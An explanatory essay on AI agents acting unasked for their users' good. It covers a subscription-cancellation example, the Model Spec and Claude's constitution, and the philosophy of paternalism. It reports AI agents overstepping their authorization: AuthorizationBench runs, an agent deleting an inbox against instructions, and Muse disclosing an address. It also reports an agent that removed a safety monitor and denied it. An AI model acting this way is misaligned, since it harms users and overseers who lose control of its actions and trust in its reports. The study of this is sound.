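# Should AI agents act on predicted user welfare without being asked?

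## What does it mean for an assistant to act unasked for the user's good?

An AI assistant, or AI agent, is a program that uses a large language model to take actions on a person's behalf. Given access to a user's accounts, it can send mail, pay bills, book travel and delete files. It usually does these things because its user told it to. It acts unasked for the user's good when it takes such an action only because it predicts that the user will end up better off. Philosophers use the term paternalism for interfering in someone's affairs without consent and for that person's own good. Lawyers have long argued over people who manage a neighbor's or relative's business without instructions, and assistants raise the same problem in ordinary household matters.

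Suppose an assistant can read its user's mail and bank records and use the user's card. It finds that a $40 subscription the user hasn't used in eight months renews tomorrow. It predicts that the user would be better off without the subscription, but nobody has asked it to do anything. The stakes are low and the prediction looks sound, so if a prediction alone can ever justify an action, this cancellation should be one of the clearest cases.

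### Details, rules and new initiatives

Suppose the user had told the assistant to book a train to Boston for Friday morning, and the assistant picked the 9:10 over the 9:40 and took an aisle seat. The user specified neither, but a booking needs a departure time and a seat, so the assistant would only be choosing details within a requested task. Suppose instead that the user had said in January, "cancel anything I haven't opened in six months." Canceling the $40 subscription would then carry out the user's rule. In the actual case there is no task under way and no rule, so the assistant would be starting something new on its own judgment. Acting unasked means taking *unrequested actions* like this one, which no instruction or standing rule of the user calls for and no requested task needs.

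*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as behavior that anticipates a user's needs "without an explicit request", and it separates help with the current task from help with some other task. It also sorts proactive work by its trigger, which may be a request in progress, an outside event, or a review that the agent runs by itself. The trigger does not determine whether anybody asked for the action. A renewal notice arriving in the inbox is an outside event, and it could trigger either a cancellation under the January rule or one that nobody ordered. A request can also lead to an unrequested action, as when the user asks for a receipt and the assistant, while searching the mailbox, finds the renewal notice and cancels the subscription.

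It is harder to tell whether a user asked for an action when they have only given a broad goal. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement of a consumer assistant, describes a person sharing a goal with Muse, which helps draw up a plan and then "advances the work on its own". A user who once said "help me spend less this year" has arguably asked for the cancellation, since dropping unused subscriptions is an obvious way to spend less. But so is selling the car, and few people who say this mean to authorize that. The vaguer the goal, the more the assistant decides, and at some point it becomes misleading to say that the user asked.

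Having permission to take an action is different from being asked to take it. An assistant's *scope* is the set of actions that the user's instructions and settings authorize. Its *delegated authority* is the power to act that the user has given it, which may be much narrower than its technical access. An assistant that can read the mailbox can also read a password-reset link, so it could probably get into the subscription account and cancel from there, but that access alone does not authorize it to cancel. Commercial products also distinguish access from authority. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that permissions govern when ChatGPT can read from a connected account or act through it, and that setting them does not connect the account. Authority can also vary by kind of action. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a developer lets an agent edit test code freely but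 wants to review every change to the application itself.

An unrequested action can therefore fall inside the scope. A user who has turned on a setting that lets the assistant manage subscriptions without checking has authorized it to cancel one, even if they never asked for that cancellation. An unrequested action outside the scope is *overreach*, whether or not it does any harm. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz gave this as one reason not to trust the current products, saying that agents could "decide to go beyond the scope of what they are told to do."

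Users do not always know where the scope ends. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported on a man who had given Muse an "always allow" permission for his online sales but still expected it to check with him before it accepted an offer or gave out his address. Muse did both without checking. His settings allowed this, but he did not think he had authorized it. A definition of scope based on settings can therefore include actions the user did not mean to allow.

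### From silence to a silent cancellation

The assistant in the subscription case can do a good deal more than cancel or not cancel.

| Response | What the assistant does | If the user does not react by tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Nothing | The subscription renews |
| Mention it | Tells the user that an unopened subscription renews tomorrow | It renews |
| Ask | Asks whether to cancel | It renews |
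| Prepare | Fills in the cancellation and waits for the user to approve it | It renews |
| Announce, with a veto window | Says it will cancel tonight unless the user objects | It ends |
| Cancel and report | Cancels, then tells the user | It ends |
| Cancel and say nothing | Cancels | It ends, and the user may never learn why |

The right-hand column changes only once, between the prepared cancellation and the veto window (a delay between announcing an action and carrying it out, during which the user can stop it). If the user doesn't respond, the subscription continues in every row down to the prepared cancellation and ends in every row from the veto window on. A veto window works much like a question for someone who reads messages promptly, but if the user is on a long flight, the agent cancels the subscription before they read the notice.

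The other steps differ in subtler ways. If the assistant only mentions the subscription, the user has to find the provider's cancellation page. Preparing the cancellation so that it needs one tap saves that effort but also makes careless approval more likely. The value of a report after the fact depends on how reversible the action is, meaning how fully, cheaply and quickly the user can undo its effects. The report is nearly as good as asking first if the provider will restart the subscription at the same price, but much less useful if the user had an old rate that the provider no longer offers, because they can't get it back. If the assistant cancels without telling the user, they have no prompt to check the decision and don't learn that their assistant acts this way. Saying and doing nothing also has a cost, since the user loses $40 if the forecast is right. Whether acting is better than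 asking depends on how likely the forecast is to be wrong and how much harm a mistaken cancellation would do.

Oh and colleagues use a coarser, three-level scale, in which an agent may *prepare* material without showing it, *suggest* something for review, or *execute* without further confirmation. The veto window, the reported cancellation and the secret one would all count as executing, although they give the user very different chances to object. But the levels did matter in their study of 30 participants. Trust fell sharply after an assistant had once acted at the wrong level for that user, even when the outcome was correct, and returning to the right level did not always restore it.

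### What the user asked for, would choose, would endorse and would benefit from

An assistant that cancels a subscription "for the user's good" might be appealing to any of four things. The user's *request* is what they have told the assistant to do. Their *choice* is what they would say if the assistant asked them now. Their *endorsement* is what they would approve after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view. Their *benefit* is whatever would leave them better off. These distinctions matter only when the four disagree. In the subscription case there is no request, and whether the other three agree depends on what the subscription is for.

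Suppose a user has a subscription to a Portuguese course and hasn't taken a lesson in eight months. If an assistant asks about it on a busy afternoon, they say to keep it, because they fully intend to get back to it. On a quiet evening, looking at how long it has been, they would admit that they won't and let it lapse. They choose to keep the course, but they would endorse canceling it, which would very likely benefit them too. An assistant that asks will get the answer they give when they are busy.

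The subscription might instead be to the local newspaper. The user doesn't read it, but they would choose to renew it and would endorse that choice on reflection, because they want the town to have reporters. Whether renewing benefits them depends on the account of welfare. They would be better off without a $40 subscription they never open if welfare consists only of money and enjoyment, but not if it also includes the success of what they care about. Philosophers have not settled which account is right, and an assistant that applies the narrower one without telling the user will cancel what is in effect a donation.

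A user might have forgotten that an online storage plan holds the only copies of some family photographs. Asked whether to cancel the plan, they say yes at once, but they would be horrified if they remembered the photographs. Choice favors canceling, while endorsement and benefit both favor renewing, and asking protects the user only if the question mentions the photographs. Requests can also become outdated. A user who once lost a work account might tell the assistant never to let anything lapse, and then change jobs. Following that instruction, the assistant would renew a subscription that the user would cancel if asked today.

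These versions can look exactly alike in the bank and mail records. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) separate the *scene*, which an observer can identify, from the *context*, which is what the scene means to the person in it. A living room, for example, calls for different behavior depending on whether it is in one's own home or someone else's. Here the scene is eight months without a login, and the context is whether that marks a lapsed ambition, a donation or a forgotten archive. Jung and colleagues have not yet tested their conceptual model, but the distinction fits this case well. They conclude that users should be able to defer, reject or modify what an agent suggests, and a user can't defer a cancellation the agent has already made.

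The four also differ in how an assistant could come to know them. A request leaves a record, and the assistant can learn the user's choice by asking. It can only partly tell whether the user endorses the action, perhaps from later thanks or complaints. It may never learn whether the user benefited, since nobody can compare the same year with and without the subscription. The assistant works from *predicted welfare*, its own forecast of how well off the action would leave the user, and in the storage case that forecast is wrong.

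*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for teaching models to offer help before anyone instructs them. In its example, a user receives an email proposing a meeting. A reactive agent waits for the user to ask for a calendar entry, while a proactive one offers to make it. The formal objective is to maximize the expected value of a variable R, which is 1 if the user accepts the agent's proposal, or if the agent proposes nothing and the user needed no help, and 0 otherwise. The dataset defines need by acceptance. Human annotators, standing in for users, marked an event as one where the user needed help if they had accepted at least one of the proposals for it.

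R is therefore an indirect measure of choice. A model that scored perfectly on it would offer to cancel the storage plan, and the user's yes would count as a success. This may be tolerable for an agent that only makes offers, since the user still decides. Once the agent acts without asking, a prediction that the user would say yes replaces their actual yes, and that prediction contains no information about the photographs.

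### The assistants of 2026

Until recently this was mostly hypothetical for consumers, because chatbots waited for a prompt. An early sign of change came on September 25, 2025. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reported that OpenAI had released a preview called Pulse, in which ChatGPT researched topics by itself, using the user's chats and any connected email and calendar, and delivered the results as cards. A user can easily ignore unrequested information, but not an unrequested purchase or a closed account.

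Products released in autumn 2026 can do both kinds of thing. Meta launched Muse in September, and OpenAI announced its dots at the end of that month. Grantham-Philips explains that such agents use the same sort of models as chatbots but run them in a loop, so they can keep taking steps when the user is not looking. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app and, by Meta's account, makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details the person mentioned only once. A dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can monitor ongoing work and "suggest or complete next steps", according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter and self-described skeptic, describes setting one up on her phone and, without typing anything further, receiving observations she found amazing. Siegler (2026) noted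 in *Profoundly Proactive* that Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after launch, but thought that most people had no idea what to do with such assistants. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists uses such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and noticing that a television the user bought weeks ago now sells for $300 less, then starting a refund request "once you approve". Except for the approval step, the refund example is nearly the same as the subscription case.

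These assistants also have access to their users' accounts and tools. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that Muse has a browser, a file system and a terminal, and that users can adjust how proactive it should be. It can pay with a one-time card number, and users decide whether it may only read their mail or also send from their account. Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager, and in the United States, Plus subscribers can have ChatGPT complete purchases with their approval. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card account can read its whole transaction history within seconds, which is what it would need to spot a forgotten subscription. Both companies have their assistants ask before sensitive actions, and Meta's examples are sending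 an email and making a purchase. Canceling a subscription is not a purchase, and on many websites it takes no email either, so whether an assistant would stop to ask depends on its developer's more detailed instructions.

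## What are today's assistants told to do, and what do they do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed instructions meant to shape their models' behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec covers the GPT models in ChatGPT and in products that other companies build on them. Anthropic's constitution covers its model, Claude. Neither company wants an assistant to treat an accurate prediction of what would benefit a user as permission to act, but OpenAI states this as a rule, while Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment. Tests and real incidents show that assistants overstep their scope fairly often, though usually for reasons that have little to do with anyone's welfare.

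### A forecast is not a decision

OpenAI issued the current version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models now take such consequential actions that following specific instructions is no longer enough. It says models must also understand people's intentions and values so that they can handle situations the instructions don't address. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation and takes it to mean understanding what people actually want.

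An assistant that tries to work out what people actually want will sometimes conclude that they want something other than what they asked for. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the old and new versions, quotes OpenAI's guidance on this. OpenAI describes two opposite mistakes. Following instructions only literally makes a model least useful in the cases its user failed to foresee, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own, which OpenAI says risks "paternalism or worse". GPT should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think longer. For example, GPT can point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has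 already made."

This settles the case of the Portuguese course, which the user would choose to keep but on reflection would drop. The assistant may point out that eight months have gone by without a lesson, but it may not cancel the course just because it expects the user to agree later, even if it is right. Mowshowitz also reports that GPT should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity they might want. Canceling a forgotten $40 subscription is such an opportunity, so the assistant should ask first.

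The new version also has a section on how models should use past conversations, stored memories and files, which an assistant would draw on to predict what a particular user wants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, summarizes it. GPT has to keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. It should not turn a request made in one setting into a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, a user who once had the assistant cancel a music service has not asked it to cancel other unused subscriptions. GPT should also weigh the usefulness of a remembered fact against the risk that it is out of date or that GPT has misread it. A user who once told an assistant never to let anything lapse may have changed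 jobs since then and no longer want everything renewed.

The rule about inferred preferences doesn't help much with unrequested actions, because there is often no instruction for the inference to override. For example, nobody told the assistant to keep the subscription. OpenAI's guidance for unclear, sensitive or costly actions matters more. According to KIberblick, GPT should disclose its assumption or ask in these cases, and should not decide silently. If the user doesn't reply, an assistant that asked would leave the subscription running, but one that only disclosed its assumption may cancel it. The passage on forecasts seems to rule out acting on a disclosed assumption about what the user would decide, but to allow it for a detail of a task the user has set, such as which train to book.

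In *OpenAI's Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company had described that second kind of case for the previous version.

There, OpenAI expected agents to fill gaps in their instructions on their own while carefully controlling the real-world effects of their work. It also committed to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This commitment matters more once an assistant acts on its own predictions, because a user who finds a subscription canceled or started can't easily tell whose interests the prediction served.

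### Side effects and who can permit them

A side effect is a consequence of an assistant's work beyond what the user asked for, such as a subscription canceled during a search for a receipt. OpenAI has long told its models to control side effects and tell users about them. Until October, neither developers nor users could change this principle, because OpenAI placed it at the root level. It is now at the user level, so users can explicitly override it.

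Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports that an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, found no practical difference, given what users could already permit. The word "explicitly" still gives some protection. Context alone can displace the Spec's weaker defaults, called guidelines, but an assistant can set aside a user-level principle only if the user says so, not because they seem relaxed about such things. A user might say, "while you're in my mailbox, deal with anything that needs dealing with." That plainly authorizes some side effects, but it doesn't specify whether they include canceling the newspaper, so the assistant is back to guessing what the instruction covers.

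A related rule that remains at the root level requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, a model that wrongly concluded it was in a test could delete real files. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the intended effects of an action are just as real. OpenAI also bars GPT from getting around a prohibition indirectly. For example, if a user tells it not to close accounts, it may not ask another agent to close them.

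Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples accompanying the rules have "overdetermined answers", meaning that every consideration supports the same answer, so neither the model nor a reader learns what to do when considerations conflict. KIberblick describes an example that seems open to this objection. An agent pays its user's bills automatically, but asks before paying one on which the bank details have changed. Almost any sensible principle would have the agent ask, because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, the money might be impossible to recover, and asking takes a minute.

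In a harder example, OpenAI's values would conflict. Suppose the user is on a long flight, the subscription renews before landing, and the provider would restart it at the same price on request. Last month the user complained about wasting money on things they never open. Faithfulness to what the user wants gives some support for canceling, as does the small harm a mistake would do. The passage on forecasts supports waiting, which would probably cost the user $40. Few people would mind much either way, but the same conflict arises at $4,000, and a worked example would show whether OpenAI means the rule to apply there too.

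### Judgment in place of rules

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) on January 21, 2026. The constitution says that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulator to get around, but says that they fail in situations nobody anticipated. It also says that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, Claude might learn more broadly that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as one of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks that the October revision may have widened the gap.

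For Claude, helping someone involves five things: what the person wants right now, the deeper goal behind the request, the unstated standards a good response should meet, the person's autonomy, and their wellbeing. Askell and colleagues illustrate the deeper goal with a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug. The programmer presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" any other bugs it notices. Hardly anyone wants bugs in their program, so the predicted benefit of fixing them is about as certain as such predictions get. Even so, Claude should normally mention the bugs and leave the decision to the programmer, although "not necessarily" gives it some room to fix them without being asked.

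Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. If the programmer wants the bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object, but should then try to do it the programmer's way. Claude should also consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Anthropic wants this to come from care for the user "without being paternalistic or dishonest". The user can ignore a remark about their stress, but could not ignore a message from Claude to their boss in the same way.

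In the subscription case, an assistant following either document would do much the same thing and tell the user about the renewal. But OpenAI's rule applies however good the forecast is, while Anthropic asks Claude to weigh considerations against each other, and Askell and colleagues insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Under Anthropic's approach, a more certain forecast and a smaller stake might in principle justify acting, though the user's autonomy would weigh against it. OpenAI's rule therefore makes an assistant's behavior easier for the user to predict, but it also leads to lost renewals and missed refunds.

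Askell and colleagues also set out when clear rules work better than judgment: when errors could do serious harm, when there is reason to doubt the decision-maker's judgment, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Acting on predicted welfare can meet all three conditions. Canceling the storage plan could destroy the only copies of a family's photographs, and the assistant can't tell from the bank records what the plan is for. If assistants were known to cancel services for their users' good, a scammer could send a fake renewal notice to trigger a cancellation. Anthropic's own reasoning thus supports something like OpenAI's rule for serious or irreversible actions, and leaves more room for judgment in small ones.

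OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that training is difficult and Claude may depart from the constitution. Constantin notes that a week before the Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Measuring overreach

The most direct evidence on whether assistants stay within their scope comes from AuthorizationBench, a set of tests released in October 2026. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. She checks and finds that it removed only promotions and unimportant mail. Most earlier safety tests measured harm, so this agent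 would have passed them. Zhang and colleagues wanted to count its actions as a failure anyway, because she had asked for suggestions.

The researchers began with 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, collected from social media and forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case they wrote what they call an authorization contract, which contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of unauthorized actions. In one case the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum about it, but the agent is not authorized to post from the user's account. In a test run, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but exceeded its authorization.

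The researchers made another 242 tasks from these 44 cases by changing one feature at a time, such as the setting (from office work to travel), whether the unauthorized action would do direct harm, or the kind of pressure on the agent to take it. Some pressures were malicious, such as planted instructions to the agent. Most were ordinary features of the task and came through the user's wording, old memories, files, or messages from other people.

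The agents then worked through all 286 tasks in a simulated environment. The environment never blocked the unauthorized action, so the tests measured the agent's own restraint. Every task could also be completed legitimately. The agent could consult a simulated user, played by another language model, who answered questions and refused any unauthorized proposal but never volunteered what the limits were.

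Zhang and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at low and high reasoning effort. They ran each model in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working step by step. The 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs. Another model judged whether each run included at least one of the listed unauthorized actions. A person checked 100 of the runs without seeing the model's verdicts and reached the same verdict on 97.

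The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort and in the same harness. It also varied by harness: GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of them and 18.9% in the third. Three of the models completed about 95% of their tasks, but completed runs included an unauthorized action about as often as runs overall (19.1%). Failing at a task could also lead an agent to overstep. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

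| Comparison | Runs with overreach |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Unauthorized action does direct harm, or does not | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious pressure or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Giving agents more time to reason made no difference, on average, to how often they exceeded their instructions. In single configurations, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none of these changes was large enough to rule out chance. The gap between harmful and harmless actions could also be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that agents went wrong more often under ordinary pressure, from an ambiguous request or a misleading old note, than in response to a planted command. This finding matters for everyday use. Developers have had strong reasons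 to train models against planted commands, which may explain part of the difference.

### Does asking keep an assistant within its scope?

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of other runs. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and task domain, the odds of overstepping were 0.60 times as high in runs with a consultation (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75). Configurations that asked more often also tended to overstep less.

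This is an association, because the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks probably make the limit easy to notice, and an agent that notices it may be more likely both to ask and to hold back. The question would then reflect the agent's awareness rather than cause its restraint. The adjustment accounts for a task's domain, such as finance or travel, but not for how visible the limit was in that task. The researchers also counted any question to the user, including ones that may have had nothing to do with authorization. To find out how much asking helps, they would have to make agents ask in a random half of the runs and compare the halves.

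Some of the effect is still very likely real, because the simulated user refused every unauthorized proposal an agent made. But real users are usually less reliable. They may be asleep, change their minds, or tap "approve" without reading, and experiments on how people respond to approval requests show how much this matters. The agents in these tests also differed widely in how often they asked. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in 8.3% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6%, so two people giving the same instruction to different assistants could have very different chances to object.

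Zhang and colleagues' tests do not justify their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. The rate in ordinary errands could be much lower, because they built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, then added pressure to do it again. Commercial assistants also have approval steps that the test environment left out. Other features of the design lower the measured rate. The judge checked only for the unauthorized actions listed for each task, so it would have missed any others. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, while an assistant such as Muse can work for hours after its user has closed the app. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the overall rate.

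### An inbox and an address

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to do anything until she approved. It started deleting her mail anyway, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer where it was working. The same arrangement had worked on a smaller test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait in the process.

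If that is right, the agent went against her instruction because it no longer had it, not because it judged some benefit to be more important. A rule that explicit instructions outrank inferred preferences gives no protection in such a case, because the model can only apply it to instructions it can still see. A safeguard outside the model that blocked any deletion without approval would have worked regardless of what the model remembered.

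In the October incident, Muse gave an online seller's address to a buyer and arranged a pickup. Muse stayed within the seller's "always allow" setting, whereas Yue's agent broke an express limit. Muse would pass a benchmark that judged authorization by the seller's settings but fail one that judged it by his expectations. OpenAI's Model Spec does not govern Meta's product, but its advice to disclose an assumption or ask when an action is sensitive would fit the case well, since a short question about the address would have exposed the misunderstanding.

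### Overreach without a forecast

We can learn little from this evidence about assistants that overstep because they expect the user to benefit. AuthorizationBench records whether an agent took an unauthorized action, but not why. The agent that posted sensitive code on a forum was apparently still working on the programming error. The one that read the finance file was looking for a number. Muse was completing a sale that its user wanted. The agent that archived unimportant mail comes closest to acting for its user's good, but it may just as well have misread a request for suggestions as a request to tidy up.

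Across 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped at nearly the same rate whether or not the action would cause direct harm. If they had overstepped because they had carefully predicted a benefit, they should have done so much less often when the action was harmful. This is weak evidence that much of the overreach did not come from careful forecasting. The agents may sometimes have failed to see the harm, and some of the harm may have fallen on people other than the user.

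The same method could test whether agents act on predicted user welfare. Researchers could ask an agent to find a receipt and give it the chance to cancel a subscription, which is unauthorized and doesn't help with the task. They would vary only how much the user would gain from the cancellation. If agents canceled more often as the gain grew, that would be evidence that they were acting on predicted welfare, and it would show how large the predicted benefit has to be before they act without asking.

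## Can a predicted benefit stand in for consent?

Anyone who defends an unrequested cancellation has to explain what takes the place of the user's consent. They might argue that the user would have agreed if asked, that the user will be glad later, or that the user agreed in advance by handing over the account. Philosophers have debated these arguments for decades, mostly about seat-belt laws and medical treatment. Canceling a $40 subscription is much milder than threatening someone with a fine, but people can still decide whether to obey a law, while an assistant that cancels has already made the decision in the user's name.

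### Mill's two arguments

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force or pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for the adult's own good. Dworkin finds two arguments behind this principle in *Paternalism* (1972), and accurate forecasts weaken only one of them.

Mill's argument against interfering is about results. He thought that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else, and care more about how their lives go. Outsiders have to rely on generalizations, which may be false or may not fit the person. Critics have doubted this since Mill's time, because many adults seem not to know their interests well or pursue them reliably. Dworkin concludes that the argument supports only a presumption against interfering, since it depends on facts that could turn out differently. An AI assistant changes some of those facts.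 Because it can count logins, it may have better information than the user about how rarely they use a subscription, though it still has less about why they keep it.

Mill also valued choosing for its own sake. He wrote that a person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", and this reason applies even when a forecast of their welfare is perfect. Choosing also exercises foresight, judgment and self-control, which improve only with use. Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers, and thought that replacing even rather stunted human beings with them would be a considerable loss. Canceling a subscription gives someone little practice at choosing, and being spared the chore may leave them more time for decisions that matter. Losing that practice is a more serious worry when an assistant runs someone's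 money, calendar and correspondence for years, because Mill thought people use their foresight, judgment and self-control in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Dworkin at first counted only interference with a person's liberty as paternalism. His later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, also covers interference with autonomy, even when the person doesn't know about it. A silent cancellation fits this wider definition fairly well, because the assistant has made a decision that was the user's to make, even though the user keeps every legal right they had.

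Mill did allow a bystander to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. Someone who hears the warning and still wants to cross may do so. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, generalizes this. He treats a choice as more voluntary the better informed the person is and the freer they are from pressure, compulsion and clouded judgment. He holds that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it must hold them back briefly to find out whether it is. The purpose is to establish "whether the choice really is his", not whether it is wise.

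Feinberg imagines a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly insists that the drug is harmless, refusing him protects him from his ignorance, which philosophers call *soft paternalism*. If he knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, refusing him for his own good would be *hard paternalism*, because it overrides an informed, voluntary choice.

The user who agrees to cancel the storage plan because they have forgotten the family photographs is in much the same position as the person on the bridge. Soft paternalism allows an assistant to wait and mention the photographs, but if the user still wants to cancel, the decision is theirs. Canceling a subscription that a user knowingly keeps to support the town's newspaper would be hard paternalism. Feinberg also explains why outsiders judge such cases badly. To decide whether a risk is reasonable, you need to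 know how likely and serious the harm is, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, whether there is a safer way to achieve it, and how much the goal is worth to them. An assistant might estimate most of these from records, but how much the newspaper matters to someone is a personal judgment.

A forgotten subscription is harder to classify, because the user isn't making any choice this month. Dworkin distinguishes people who give the wrong weight to something they value from people who fail to act on their own preferences. He puts himself in the second group, because he neglects to fasten his seat belt even though he weighs the risks as everyone else does. The case for stepping in is stronger for this group, because nobody is imposing someone else's values on them. A user who has meant to cancel for months but hasn't done it is in Dworkin's position, but their bank records may look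 the same as the newspaper supporter's. *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, a chapter by Jason Hanna, concludes that philosophers have found the distinction surprisingly difficult to draw even in theory.

The bystander at the bridge can also justify stepping in because there is no time to give a warning and the person can still cross afterward. An assistant usually lacks both justifications. It can normally send a message in a second, and a cancellation may lose the user a price they can't get back. Soft paternalism therefore supports pausing and informing the user more readily than completing the cancellation. The case closest to the bridge is the user who is unreachable on a long flight and whose provider would restart the subscription on request. If the provider would refund a renewal but not restore an old rate, letting the subscription renew keeps the user's choice open.

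Feinberg rejected hard paternalism however small the matter. Malm quotes him in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) as calling sovereignty over one's own affairs "an all or nothing concept". Feinberg was writing about the criminal law, but if the same principle governed assistants, it wouldn't matter that the newspaper subscription costs only $40. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), considers such absolutism fanatical. In his view, rights protect interests, and an intrusion can damage an interest a great deal or hardly at all. He thinks we should intrude when the intrusion is slight and the good at stake is enormous. This argument is persuasive for seat belt rules, but it gives little support for acting unasked on the subscription, where both the intrusion and the good are slight.

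### "The user would agree if asked"

An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for one, which she can't give but surely would if she were awake. Enoch (2017) begins *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* with this case because her hypothetical consent seems to matter, then gives two reasons to think it can't.

One is that consent is a power, and a power has its effect only when someone uses it. A runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work of its own. Applied to the subscription, it runs as follows:

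1. The assistant may cancel because the user would have agreed.
2. The user would have agreed because they never open the subscription and would rather have the $40.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the assistant may cancel because the user never opens the subscription and would rather have the $40.

The user's imagined agreement no longer plays any part in the argument, because "they would have said yes" only restates the claim that canceling would be good for them, and that claim was supposed to need consent. Enoch grants that hypothetical consent could still serve as evidence, just as a Christian may ask what Jesus would do without believing that an act is right because Jesus would do it. A predicted yes could likewise be evidence for an assistant, but the storage plan shows how weak such evidence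 can be.

There may also be no single fact about what the user would say. The person with the unused Portuguese course would keep it if asked on a busy afternoon but drop it on a quiet evening. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. People are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. One could instead ask what a fully informed and rational user would say, but Dworkin warns that disputes about what rational people would accept can really be disagreements about values. An assistant that assumed no rational person pays for a newspaper they don't read would be judging the user's values rather than predicting their answer.

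Enoch replies to the two objections by separating two things people want from autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over one's own affairs. *Nonalienation* means, roughly, that what happens in one's life fits one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can show that an action fits what people care about, but it can't give them a say they never had. Suppose the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist who would refuse the transfusion. Her hypothetical refusal seems to count against treating her even if the transfusion would save her life, so it isn't just another way of describing what is good for her.

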